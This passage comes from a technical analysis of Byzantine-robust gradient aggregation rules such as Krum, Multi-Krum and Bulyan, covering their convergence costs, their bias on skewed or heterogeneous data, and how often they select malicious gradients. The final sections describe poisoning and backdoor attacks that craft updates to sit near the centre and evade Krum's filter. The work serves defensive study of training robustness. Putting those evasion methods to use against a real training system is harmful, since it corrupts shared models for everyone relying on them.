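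T = 2κΔ/ε + 2κΔR/ε² = (2κΔ/ε)(1 + R/ε).

The curvature term, 2κΔ/ε, is the number of steps needed with exact gradients, and it does not depend on the workers. The noise term, 2κΔR/ε², is proportional to R, so it is 20 times as large for Krum as for the honest average. In the running example, where V is 1, setting ε to 0.04 makes the noise term 25 times the curvature term for Krum and 1.25 times for the honest average. The total is then 26 times the curvature term for Krum and 2.25 times for the honest average, so Krum takes 11.6 times as many steps.

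This is a ratio of two upper bounds, and actual training could be faster under either rule. The division into two terms is real, however, because it also appears in a lower bound that Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. Their bound has the same curvature term, independent of the number of workers, and a noise term proportional to the variance divided by the number of honest workers. It has a second noise term that grows with the share of workers the server assumes to be malicious and does not shrink as the system adds workers.

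### The published slowdown ratios

El-Mhamdi and colleagues report the slowdown for runs in which every worker is honest. They define it as the number of steps averaging needs divided by the number the rule needs, so a smaller value means a slower rule. The slowdown factor is the inverse, the rule's steps divided by averaging's. Their definition can mislead. In *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, the first version of the same work, El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019) describe a system with f = 0.01n as suffering "only a 99% slowdown", meaning that it runs at 99 per cent of averaging's speed.

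| Rule | Published ratio | Ratio for n = 25, f = 5 | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | up to 1/n | 0.04 | up to 25 |
| Multi-Krum | (n − f − 2)/n | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| multi-Bulyan | (n − 2f − 2)/n | 0.52 | 1.92 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a very short proof of the ratio m/n for Multi-Krum, based on the rule averaging m gradient estimates and SGD "converges in O(1/m)". They do not specify which quantity is O(1/m), and the result depends on which one they mean.

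If they mean the number of steps, the claim is true only of the noise term. Unlimited workers would not train a model in zero steps, since the curvature term would remain. The bound above gives a ratio of

(1 + V/(nε)) / (1 + V/(mε)),

which always lies between m/n and 1 and approaches m/n when the noise is much larger than the target. With V/ε = 25, the slowdown factor against the average of all 25 workers is 13 for Krum instead of 25, and 1.19 for Multi-Krum instead of 1.39. The ratio m/n is therefore a worst case. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui in fact wrote Ω(m/n), a lower limit on relative speed up to a constant, and the later version dropped the Ω.

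If O(1/m) refers to the error that remains at a fixed learning rate, it is correct but cannot be converted into a ratio of steps. *High-Probability Convergence of SGD via Batched Updates* (2026) gives a bound of this kind, in which the curvature term falls with the number of updates and the noise term falls only with the number of gradients averaged in each update. A rule with a larger noise term therefore cannot make up for it by taking more steps at the same learning rate.

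*AGGREGATHOR*, a 2019 software framework by Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, includes a third version of the theorem with a different exponent. It uses the same argument with O(1/√m) and obtains √(m/n), or 0.85 for Multi-Krum in the running example. The square root applies to the error after a fixed number of steps. When noise dominates, the bound guarantees an average squared gradient of about √(2κΔR/T), which is proportional to 1/√m. Reaching the same error requires keeping R/T constant, so T has to grow in proportion to R, and the ratio of steps is again m/n.

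### The gradient noise scale

To use the bound, one has to know how the noise compares with the gradient in a real network. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced a quantity for this, the gradient noise scale. They calculated how much a single step can lower the loss when the gradient comes from a batch of B examples. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of one example's gradient and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the local curvature. The best learning rate and the expected improvement are both 1/(1 + B_noise/B) times what they would be with an exact gradient, where

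B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(gᵀHg).

If the curvature is the same in every direction, this reduces to B_simple = tr(Σ)/‖g‖², which is the batch size at which the noise is as large as the gradient itself. If the noise scale stays roughly constant, the number of steps to a given loss is

S = S_min(1 + B_noise/B),

where S_min is the number of steps with exact gradients. This has the same form as the convergence bound, because R/‖g‖² equals B_simple/B.

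For a rule that keeps m honest gradients, B is mb, because the examples behind the discarded gradients contribute nothing to the update. With b = 32, Krum has B = 32 and the average of 20 honest workers has B = 640. At a noise scale of 800, Krum needs (1 + 800/32) S_min = 26 S_min steps and the average needs (1 + 800/640) S_min = 2.25 S_min steps, so the ratio is again 11.6. In the running example V = 1, so tr(Σ) = 32, and the three noise scales in the table correspond to gradients of length 1, 0.2 and 0.02.

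| Slowdown factor against the average of 20 honest workers | Noise scale 32 | Noise scale 800 | Noise scale 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.9 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Bulyan | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 12 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 18 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

The table assumes that every gradient kept comes from an honest worker, and for Bulyan it uses the error of about 0.14V calculated for 25 honest workers. Krum's factor is small only when one worker's batch is about as large as the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues measured noise scales of 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase of training an image classifier on ImageNet, a large photo collection. At 32 examples per worker, Krum's factor there would be between 15 and 20.

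Researchers disagree about how far to trust the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues compared it with the critical batch size, the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Across tasks whose critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to over 10 million, the simple noise scale usually predicted the right order of magnitude. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, objects that the prediction relies on strong assumptions, and measures the critical batch size directly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that for language models the simple noise scale can be too low by orders of magnitude.

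Underestimating the noise scale matters most when the estimate is small. If the estimate is 32 but the critical batch size is 3,200, Krum's factor is 16.8 instead of 1.9. If the estimate is already 80,000, even a large underestimate changes the factor very little, because it cannot exceed 20.

### Steps, examples and time

The slowdown factor measures the increase in steps. Every honest worker still processes its 32 examples at each step, whether or not the server uses the result, so the number of examples processed rises by the same factor. The number of examples that influence the model scales differently. The table assumes a noise scale of 800 and S_min = 1,000.

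| Rule | Steps | Examples processed by 20 honest workers | Examples behind the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 | 2,250 | 1.44 million | 1.44 million |
| Multi-Krum, m = 18 | 2,389 | 1.53 million | 1.38 million |
| Krum | 26,000 | 16.6 million | 0.83 million |

Krum's model reaches the same loss as the averaged model after learning from fewer examples, because training with small batches uses each example more efficiently. One honest machine working alone with batches of 32 would also need 26,000 steps and 0.83 million examples. The machines process the other 15.8 million examples only because no one knows which machine to trust.

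With a fixed budget of gradient computations, larger batches mean fewer steps. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023) minimises a convergence bound under such a budget and finds that the best batch size grows with the share of malicious workers and with the cube root of the budget. If c, the constant in the formula that measures the quality of the aggregation rule, is 1, then going from one malicious worker in 25 to five multiplies the best batch size by 2.6. The theorem covers rules whose distance from the honest average vanishes when nobody is malicious. Krum's distance does not vanish, so a larger batch can help it even without an attack. At a noise scale of 800, doubling the batch size b from 32 to 64 cuts Krum's steps from 26,000 to 13,500 and raises the number of examples processed by only 4 per cent.

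Training time also depends on how long each step takes. Krum's steps take longer than averaging's because the server still waits for every worker and must also calculate the distances between gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues timed training with 19 workers, f = 4, no attack and an image classifier of 1.75 million parameters. Ordinary averaging in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes 9 seconds. Multi-Krum took 19 per cent longer and Bulyan 43 per cent. Aggregation accounted for 27 per cent of Multi-Krum's running time and 52 per cent of Bulyan's. These shares would be smaller for a model whose gradients take longer to compute.

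Damaskinos and colleagues attribute both delays entirely to computation because a median rule, which they describe as using only one gradient, converged in as many steps as averaging when each worker had 250 examples. But if the median works coordinate by coordinate, as Bulyan's does, then with Gaussian noise it is about as precise as an average of 12 of the 19 gradients. That is close to the 13 that Multi-Krum keeps, so their reasoning holds for Multi-Krum. It would not hold for Krum, and some of Bulyan's delay may come from extra steps.

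They also found that declaring a larger f makes each step faster, because the rules then count fewer neighbours and run fewer rounds of selection. The updates also become noisier. In their runs, raising f from 1 to 4 made Multi-Krum slightly slower overall and Bulyan slightly faster.

### Learning rate and training phase

All of these factors assume that each rule runs at its own best learning rate. With plain SGD and a noise scale of 800, the best learning rate is 1/26 of the noise-free value for Krum and 1/2.25 of it for the honest average, so a user who switches from averaging to Krum should divide the learning rate by 11.6. Otherwise the learning rate is 11.6 times Krum's best value, and McCandlish and colleagues note that the loss may rise once it exceeds twice the best value.

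The opposite mistake is to give both rules the same low learning rate, which slows averaging down and makes Krum's disadvantage look smaller than it is. At learning rate γ, the expected improvement from one step is γ‖g‖²(1 − γ/(2γ_best)), where γ_best is the best learning rate for that rule. If γ is no higher than Krum's γ_best, the bracket is at least one half for Krum and at most 1 for averaging, so averaging can be at most twice as fast per step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested their rules on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 3,000 steps for every rule. They compared the highest accuracy reached, which does not measure the ratio in their theorem.

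Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the update, needs a smaller learning-rate correction. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of noise-scale measurements, includes runs that double Adam's learning rate when the batch grows fourfold. Under this square-root rule, a batch 20 times smaller needs a learning rate about 4.5 times lower. This is only a starting point for tuning, because McCandlish and colleagues found that the exponent relating Adam's learning rate to batch size varies between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task.

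The factor by which Krum increases the number of steps also changes during a run. As the loss falls, the gradient shrinks while the noise stays roughly the same, so the noise scale rises, typically by a factor of ten or more. Krum's factor is therefore smallest at the beginning. Suppose a run has two phases, each with S_min = 1,000, and the noise scale is 32 in the first and 800 in the second. Krum needs 2,000 steps in the first phase and 26,000 in the second, while the honest average needs 1,050 and 2,250, so Krum takes 8.5 times as many steps overall. Averaging the two phases' factors, 1.9 and 11.6, gives 6.7, which is too low because most of the steps fall in the noisier phase. In language-model training, the directly measured critical batch size starts small, grows quickly and then levels off, so Krum's factor should level off too.

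### Estimating the cost before a run

A short pilot run with trusted workers and plain averaging provides most of what the conversion requires. It should use a well-tuned learning rate, because one that is too low inflates the noise scale. The pilot model can be smaller than the final one. *OpenGNS* finds roughly the same noise scale across model sizes at equal training loss, at least when the learning rate and initialisation scale properly with the network's width.

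1. Find the rule's effective batch size by dividing b by its squared error in units of V. For b = 32 this is 32 for Krum, 576 for Multi-Krum with m = 18, and about 230 for Bulyan.
2. At each pilot step, record the mean squared length of the individual gradients, P, and the squared length of their average, Q. Their expected values are ‖g‖² + V and ‖g‖² + V/n. It follows that V ≈ n(P − Q)/(n − 1) and ‖g‖² ≈ (nQ − P)/(n − 1). Average both estimates over many steps before dividing, because the estimate of ‖g‖² is a small difference between noisy numbers.
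3. Calculate the noise scale as b·V/‖g‖². With 25 workers, P = 1.04 and Q = 0.08 give V = 1, ‖g‖² = 0.04 and a noise scale of 800.
4. Check it directly by training to the same loss with batches of B and 2B examples, tuning the learning rate for each. If the smaller batch needs r times as many steps, the formula for S gives a noise scale of 2B(r − 1)/(2 − r). A ratio of 1.5 means 2B, and a ratio close to 2 means that noise dominates.
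5. Repeat the measurement at several values of the loss, add up the predicted steps for each phase, and divide the rule's total by averaging's.
6. Multiply by the ratio of the two rules' measured times per step to get the factor for total time.

For language models, published scaling laws give a rough estimate of the critical batch size before any pilot run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law from Zhang and colleagues that puts it at 22.91·D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens, which is about 390,000 tokens for a run of one billion and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. Definitions vary, however. *OpenGNS* places the critical batch size where the overhead exceeds 20 per cent, while McCandlish and colleagues place it where the number of examples has doubled. On their curve, the 20 per cent point is at about a fifth of the noise scale, so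 anyone who puts a figure based on the 20 per cent definition into the formula for S without adjusting it will underestimate how much extra training Krum needs.

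## Checking for bias that more training does not remove

Ghadimi and Lan's convergence bound requires a gradient estimate that is correct on average. Krum's output is guaranteed to meet this requirement only when the noise is symmetric. With other noise, its average can differ from the true gradient even if every worker is honest, and further training then moves the model toward the wrong parameters.

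At fixed parameters, the bias of a rule F is β = E[F] − g, where the expectation is over the workers' random batches. The rule's expected squared error is ‖β‖² + R, where R now stands for the variance of the output around its own mean. For a learning rate γ of at most 1/κ, smoothness implies that one step lowers the expected loss by at least (γ/2)(‖g‖² − ‖β‖²) − κγ²R/2. Adding up T steps gives

average of E‖g‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + κγR + average of ‖β‖².

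The third term is new, and neither more steps nor a lower learning rate reduces it. If the target is an average squared gradient of 0.04, as in the running example, a squared bias of 0.05 may prevent training from reaching that target.

### Gradients of plus or minus one

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give three counterexamples to rules they call "middle-seekers", among them Krum, Bulyan and the median. In the simplest, each of an odd number of workers sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and the average of n workers has an expected squared error of 1/n. Krum returns one of the received values, so its squared error is 1 regardless of the number of workers.

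Krum's error here is noise rather than bias, because by symmetry it returns +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to 0. Suppose the loss is (x − ξ)²/2, averaged over ξ = ±1, so that a worker's gradient is x − ξ and the minimum is at x = 0. Training with Krum is then as noisy as training on one machine, but x still converges to 0 if the learning rate decreases suitably.

Krum is biased when the split is unequal. Suppose each worker draws ξ = +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, so the mean is 0.2. A vector on the majority side has more neighbours at distance zero, so Krum always returns the majority's value. Among 25 workers, +1 has the majority in 84.6 per cent of draws, and Krum's average output is 0.846 − 0.154 = 0.69. Adding workers makes the bias worse because +1 is then more likely to have the majority.

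| Rule | Average output, even split | Average output, 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all workers | 0 | 0.20 |
| Multi-Krum, 25 workers, m = 18 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Krum, 25 workers | 0 | 0.69 |
| Krum, 101 workers | 0 | 0.96 |

With the same quadratic loss, training with Krum and 25 workers now settles around 0.69 instead of 0.2. Multi-Krum still has two thirds of Krum's bias here, although its efficiency under Gaussian noise is 0.72. It keeps the whole majority and fills the remaining places from the minority, so when 15 workers send +1 and 10 send −1, its output is (15 − 3)/18 = 0.67.

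### A long tail on one side

Bias can arise even without two separate clusters. Karimireddy and colleagues also consider the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has a single peak at 1 and a long right tail. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, but its median is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. A rule that returns the median is therefore off by about 0.24, however many workers there are.

Krum's output is lower still. With many workers, Krum approximates least trimmed squares, and for this density the most compact group of values is always at the bottom of the range. If f is a fifth of n, each score covers about 80 per cent of the values, and Krum's output approaches the mean of the lowest 80 per cent, which is 1.23. If f is just under half of n, the output approaches 1.11. Declaring more malicious workers than there are increases the bias, because Krum then ignores more of the tail.

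### Learning only the common digits

The third counterexample uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Karimireddy and colleagues removed images so that each class had half as many as the one before. The most common digit made up half of the remaining data, the next a quarter, and the rarest about a thousandth. They shuffled the images and divided them equally among 16 workers, all honest. At each of the 800 steps, every worker computed its gradient from a single image.

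Krum and two kinds of median reached only 75 per cent accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. The models had learned to recognise only those two of the ten digits. The test set was thinned out in the same way as the training set, so the 75 per cent figure understates the failure. On a balanced test set, such a model would score about 20 per cent. The trimmed mean, applied to each coordinate, was not limited to 75 per cent.

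Gradients from images of the same digit are much closer together than gradients from different digits. On average, 8 of the 16 workers hold the most common digit at any step, so the most compact group of gradients nearly always comes from common digits. This probably continues after the model learns those digits, because the gradients of correctly classified images are close to zero and therefore close to each other. Krum can then keep selecting them while the parameters hardly move.

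### What Theorem I states

Karimireddy and colleagues sum up the counterexamples in their Theorem I. They assume a smooth loss that is bounded below and workers whose gradients are independent, unbiased and of bounded variance. They state that, on some simple convex problems that meet these assumptions, ordinary distributed SGD converges, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the received vectors) do not converge to the optimum. This holds for any number of workers, with none of them malicious.

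The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that they are typical. Gaussian noise satisfies the same assumptions and produces no bias. The evenly split ±1 example would not prove the theorem, because Krum can still reach the optimum there. The power-law example does prove it, because with the loss (x − ξ)²/2, averaging converges to 1.5 and Krum does not.

### Workers with different data

So far, every worker has drawn from the same data. In federated learning, workers usually draw from different data, and the true gradient g is then the average of their expected gradients. Krum selects the worker whose gradient is most typical, and in high dimension a small difference is enough to make a gradient atypical.

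In the running example, noise gives the average squared distance from a worker to its neighbours a standard deviation of only about 0.0015V between workers. If one worker's expected gradient differs from the others' by a squared distance of 0.01V, one per cent of the noise variance, its squared distance from every other worker rises by 0.01V. That is more than six standard deviations, so Krum will almost never select it. Losing one worker this similar to the rest does little harm, but if the worker's data differ greatly from the others', the model never learns from them.

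*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tested this on MNIST with no malicious workers and 32 images per worker per step. The main text gives 20 workers and the appendix 24. The most common digit was about 500 times as frequent as the rarest. In one version, all workers sampled from the same mixture. In the other, the images were sorted by digit and split into equal blocks, so most workers saw only one digit. After 4,500 steps, averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy in both versions. Krum reached 97.95 per cent with the shared mixture and 89.9 per cent with the sorted data. Its results with the sorted data also varied by almost five percentage points between runs. The three most common digits make up about 87.5 per cent of a dataset with this imbalance, so Krum had learned little beyond those.

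Real hospital data show the same problem. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained models on medical records divided by the institutions that collected them, with six participants, f = 1 and no attack. On breast-cancer survival data, Krum scored 69.0 on a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, against 82.0 for averaging. On images of skin lesions, its balanced accuracy was 23.2 per cent, against 49.6. All rules trained for the same number of rounds, so slow convergence may explain some of the gap. The selection counts are more direct evidence of bias, and they show that the worker Krum treats as typical need not have much data. In the cancer data, Krum selected the smallest region, Canada, with 40 patients, in about 73 per cent of rounds, which is 4.4 times an equal share. It never selected the South, which had 156 patients. In the skin data, it never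 selected the centre that held 53 per cent of the images.

A small average loss can hide a large one for patients whose data an aggregation rule discards. Multi-Krum, which kept five of the six updates, lost only 0.8 points on the cancer data and 1.6 on the skin data. But one skin centre had no influence on the result, and accuracy at the worst-served centre fell from 43.8 to 36.8 per cent.

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) warn in *SpectralKrum* that Krum may oscillate between groups of honest workers. This oscillation is only noise if Krum selects each group in proportion to its size, but it causes bias if Krum selects some groups more often than that. Their mean accuracy for Krum on CIFAR-10, 26 to 28 per cent, cannot be used to distinguish noise from bias because it comes from runs under attack.

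Robustness itself causes some of this bias. Suppose that 20 honest workers send 0 and 5 honest workers send 1. A server that must tolerate five malicious workers has to output 0, because the five workers sending 1 might be malicious and the other 20 agree exactly. The honest average is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the honest gradients' spread of 0.16. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that any rule with a guarantee against f malicious workers out of n has, in the worst case, a squared error of at least f/(n − f) times the spread when no worker is malicious. A better score cannot remove this error, although averaging random groups of gradients before running Krum (bucketing) reduces the bias in practice.

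### When large batches remove the bias

Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise is then nearly Gaussian. A worker's gradient is an average over b examples, so by the central limit theorem its distribution becomes more symmetric as b grows. In one dimension, the skewness and the standard deviation both fall like 1/√b. Krum's bias is roughly proportional to their product, so it falls like 1/b. The squared bias then falls like 1/b², faster than the noise variance, which falls like 1/b. In the 60/40 example, if each worker averages 32 draws instead of sending one, the least-trimmed-squares approximation gives a bias of about 0.005 instead of 0.49.

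High dimension helps too, provided that the noise is spread over many directions. Let u be the unit vector along β, and let λ_max be the largest variance of the noise in any one direction. The length of the bias is the expected value of the selected worker's error along u. The square of that error is at most the sum of all n workers' squared errors along u, which has an expected value of at most nλ_max. Therefore

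‖β‖² ≤ nλ_max.

With isotropic noise in the running example, this limit is 25V/1,000,000 = 0.000025V, no matter how skewed the individual coordinates are. The same limit applies to Multi-Krum. The bias can therefore be substantial only if the noise is concentrated in a few directions, such as the difference between common and rare classes. The one-dimensional counterexamples are the extreme case because all their noise lies in one direction.

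The argument from large batches holds only if all workers sample from the same data. Otherwise, a larger batch reduces the noise within each worker but not the differences between workers, and Krum may select the same worker at every step. The argument also requires that the gradients of single examples not be too heavy-tailed, and Karimireddy and colleagues consider heavy tails a real concern for language tasks.

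Finally, "large" has to mean large enough to contain the rare examples. In the thinned-out MNIST data, a batch of 32 includes the rarest digit only about 3 per cent of the time, and a worker would need some 10,000 images to expect ten examples of it. Overall accuracy cannot rule out bias against the rare digits, because a model that had never learned the three rarest would lose only about 0.7 points on that test set. With shared data and batches of 32, Krum could therefore be biased against them even though it reaches 97.95 per cent, compared with 98.79 for averaging.

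### A test at fixed parameters

A direct test is to stop training at a checkpoint, draw many fresh batches, and compare the rule's average output with the average of the honest gradients. The parameters must stay fixed because the true gradient changes with them. The test needs trusted workers, or one machine that simulates them with the same division of data, because attackers would add their own bias.

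1. Load a checkpoint and set n, f and b to the values planned for the real run.
2. In each of K rounds, let every worker draw a new batch and compute its gradient. Calculate the rule's output F and the plain average A, but do not update the model.
3. Record D = F − A, and which workers the rule selected. It is enough to store the running sum of D and the running sum of ‖D‖².
4. Let D̄ be the mean of D over the K rounds and S the mean of ‖D‖². Estimate the squared bias as (K‖D̄‖² − S)/(K − 1).
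5. Compare this with the squared length of the true gradient, estimated from the same batches, and with the target ε.
6. Repeat at several checkpoints, including a late one.

The correction in step 4 is necessary because noise makes ‖D̄‖² positive even for an unbiased rule. For Krum in the running example, 200 rounds of pure noise would give a ‖D̄‖² of about 0.96V/200 = 0.0048V. The corrected estimate would average zero in that case, with a standard error of about 1.4V/(K√d_eff), or 0.001V if the effective dimension is 40. With 25 workers, 200 rounds take about as much computation as 200 training steps.

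While the bias is shorter than the true gradient, the expected update still points downhill, and a small enough step lowers the loss on average. Progress can stop once the bias is as long as the gradient. A bias that is harmless early in training may matter later, when the gradient has shrunk, so the test should include a late checkpoint.

The selection counts help to find the cause. If the 25 workers are interchangeable, each should win about 8 of the 200 rounds, give or take 3. Malkani's measure of relative influence is a worker's share of wins divided by its nominal share. A worker that never wins probably has unusual data. But equal counts do not rule out bias. In the MNIST experiment with shuffled data, every worker was equally likely to hold a common digit, so all of them should win equally often even though the rare digits still lose.

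To detect that kind of bias, one can calculate the average gradient of each class on trusted data and take its inner product with D̄. A negative value means that the rule's updates reduce the loss on that class less than averaging would.

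## Counting how often the chosen gradient is malicious

When some workers are malicious, the one gradient that Krum keeps may come from one of them. The share of steps in which this happens, called the selection rate, can be anywhere from 0 to 1. It depends mainly on whether the malicious vectors are closer to the true gradient g than the honest gradients are.

### Three reference cases

Workers that send crude outliers, such as random numbers or greatly enlarged gradients, have a selection rate near 0. In the seven-vector example, Y's score was almost eighteen times the winner's. In a million dimensions, a vector can lose while being much closer to the others than Y was, because an extra squared distance of 0.01V from the other workers is enough.

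If attackers follow the protocol for a while to avoid suspicion, their vectors are statistically like honest ones. All 25 vectors are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the chosen vector is malicious at the rate f/n, or 20 per cent, as with a random choice. This does not hold when workers have different data. In Malkani's cancer records, one honest participant out of six was selected in about 73 per cent of rounds. If that participant had been malicious but had sent the same updates, its selection rate would have been the same. The right baseline in such cases is the share of steps in which the same workers are selected when they behave honestly.

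The rate can approach 1 when malicious vectors lie nearer the centre than any honest gradient. Let M be a malicious vector at squared distance r² from g, and suppose that M does not depend on the honest workers' noise. Its expected squared distance from an honest gradient Gⱼ is

E‖M − Gⱼ‖² = r² + V.

By the same calculation, the squared distance between two honest gradients is V + V = 2V, so M is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other when r² is less than V. Honest gradients are almost never this close to g, because nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at squared distance V from it. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) makes the same point about individual parameters: even the best honest worker has at least a few that are far from the mean.

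The table gives the scores when one of the 25 workers is malicious and the noise is isotropic.

| Squared distance of the malicious vector from g | Its Krum score | Typical honest score | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18V | 35V | near 1 |
| 0.99V | 35.8V | 36.0V | near 1 |
| About V, drawn like an honest gradient | 36V | 36V | 0.04 |
| 1.01V | 36.2V | 36V | near 0 |
| 10V | 198V | 36V | near 0 |

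The rate changes abruptly around V because the honest scores are almost equal. It changes more gradually when a few directions carry much of the noise. With an effective dimension of 40, the honest gradients' squared distances from g have a standard deviation of about 0.22V, so some honest gradients would beat a vector at 0.99V. Colluders can win from farther away than a lone attacker, even from beyond V, if their vectors lie close together, because each then has the others as near neighbours.

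*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that every defence that filters or limits updates but still lets the model learn has a deviation threshold below which a malicious update passes. For Krum and a single attacker in the running example, the calculation above puts this threshold at a squared distance of about V.

### What Krum's proof bounds

Krum's robustness proof remains valid even if the selection rate is 1. Its main argument, from Blanchard and colleagues, has four steps.

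1. Take the squared distance from Krum's output to the average of its honest neighbours. Split its expected value into n terms, one for each worker that Krum might select. Each term includes an indicator, which is 1 if Krum selects that worker and 0 otherwise.
2. For an honest winner, the expected squared distance is at most 2V.
3. A malicious winner's score is no higher than any honest worker's score, and every neighbour in an honest worker's score is no farther away than some other honest vector. The expected squared distance is therefore at most a multiple of V that depends only on n and f.
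4. Add up the n bounds as if every indicator were 1.

The expected value of a worker's indicator is the probability that Krum selects that worker. The sum of these probabilities over the malicious workers is the rate at which Krum selects a malicious vector. Step 4 replaces each probability with 1, so the result limits how far a selected malicious vector can be from the true gradient but contains no information about how often Krum selects one.

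Blanchard and colleagues compare their argument to the median. The median of more than 2f numbers always lies between two honest values, even when a malicious worker sent it. A later proof by Chen and colleagues treats honest and malicious winners alike, because it starts from a bound that holds whoever sent the winning vector. The winner has the lowest score, so its score cannot exceed the average score of the honest workers, which is at most twice the sum of their squared distances from their own mean.

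El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a stronger claim in the introduction to their 2019 paper, where they describe Krum's selection step as ensuring an update "using a gradient from a worker that behaves correctly". The proof does not support this, and the table above shows it is false in general. The paper also contradicts the claim a few pages later, describing vectors that mislead training but that a rule with Krum's guarantee would still select.

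### Measured rates

The best-known count comes from *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018). One of ten agents was malicious (f/n = 10 per cent), all ten took part in every step, and their data came from the same distribution. The agents trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, and the attacker wanted it to label one sandal as a sneaker while remaining accurate on other images. A version of Krum that sums distances instead of squared distances selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 steps, or 65 per cent. In a second run, when the attacker did not try to preserve accuracy, Krum selected its update in 34 of 40 steps and the model became nearly useless.

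With only 40 steps, the estimates are imprecise. If the steps were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the first rate would run from 50 to 78 per cent. But each selection changes the model from which the next step starts, so wins may come in clusters. If the correlation between successive steps were 0.5 and faded geometrically, the 40 steps would carry as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 39 and 84 per cent. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs. The rate is still far above the baseline, since a worker with a 10 per cent chance at each independent step would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁶ of winning 26 or more of the 40.

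*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) gives more recent counts. In each of 100 rounds, the server sampled ten of 100 clients, three of them malicious, and set f to 3. The clients had different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images. The attackers tried to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Krum selected a malicious update in 9 rounds with a baseline attack and in 29 rounds when the attackers optimised their updates for selection.

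| Experiment | Malicious participants per step | f/n | Steps won by a malicious update | 95% interval if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues, accuracy preserved | 1 of 10 | 10% | 26 of 40 | 50–78% |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, accuracy ignored | 1 of 10 | 10% | 34 of 40 | 71–93% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, baseline attack | 3 of 10 | 30% | 9 of 100 | 5–16% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, optimised attack | 3 of 10 | 30% | 29 of 100 | 21–39% |

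Even with the optimised attack, the rule therefore chose a malicious gradient no more often than a random choice among the ten clients would have. The attack raised the rate from well below f/n to about f/n, which was enough that, by the end of training, the backdoor worked on every test image with the trigger. The 2018 experiment found much higher rates with a single attacker, but it used different data, a different network and a different method of attack, so the comparison does not show that more attackers make selection less likely.

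McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, recorded which updates were selected in every round, with one malicious client out of ten. When the attacker only trained on poisoned data, Multi-Krum with m = 3 excluded its update because at least three other clients had lower scores. When the attacker also adjusted its updates to resemble normal ones, Multi-Krum selected them in some rounds and not in others. This variation is a reason to doubt that rounds are independent, and a single average over the run would hide it.

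An attacker may not need great resources to have malicious gradients chosen often. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued that finding the most harmful vector that a rule like Krum would still select could take about 10²⁰ operations per step for 100 workers and a billion parameters. That estimate assumes the attacker collects every honest gradient and searches to very high precision. In the experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, the attackers never saw the honest updates, and training took only 1.29 times as long as with an older attack. The attack by Baruch and colleagues also needed only the corrupted workers' data. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted on MNIST, Krum did worst of the defences they compared because it selected the malicious parameters.

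### The malicious share of an update

Krum selects a single gradient, so each step is either wholly honest or wholly malicious. Multi-Krum averages m gradients, of which at most f can be malicious, so the malicious share of its update is at most min(m, f)/m. The share can reach this maximum because the server scores each gradient separately. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) notes that any single malicious gradient close to its neighbours therefore escapes detection.

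The table shows the average malicious share in the running example, with five malicious workers.

| Malicious vectors | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = 12 | Multi-Krum, m = 18 | Multi-Krum, m = 20 | Average of all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude outliers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Like honest gradients | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Nearer the centre than any honest gradient | 100% | 42% | 28% | 25% | 20% |

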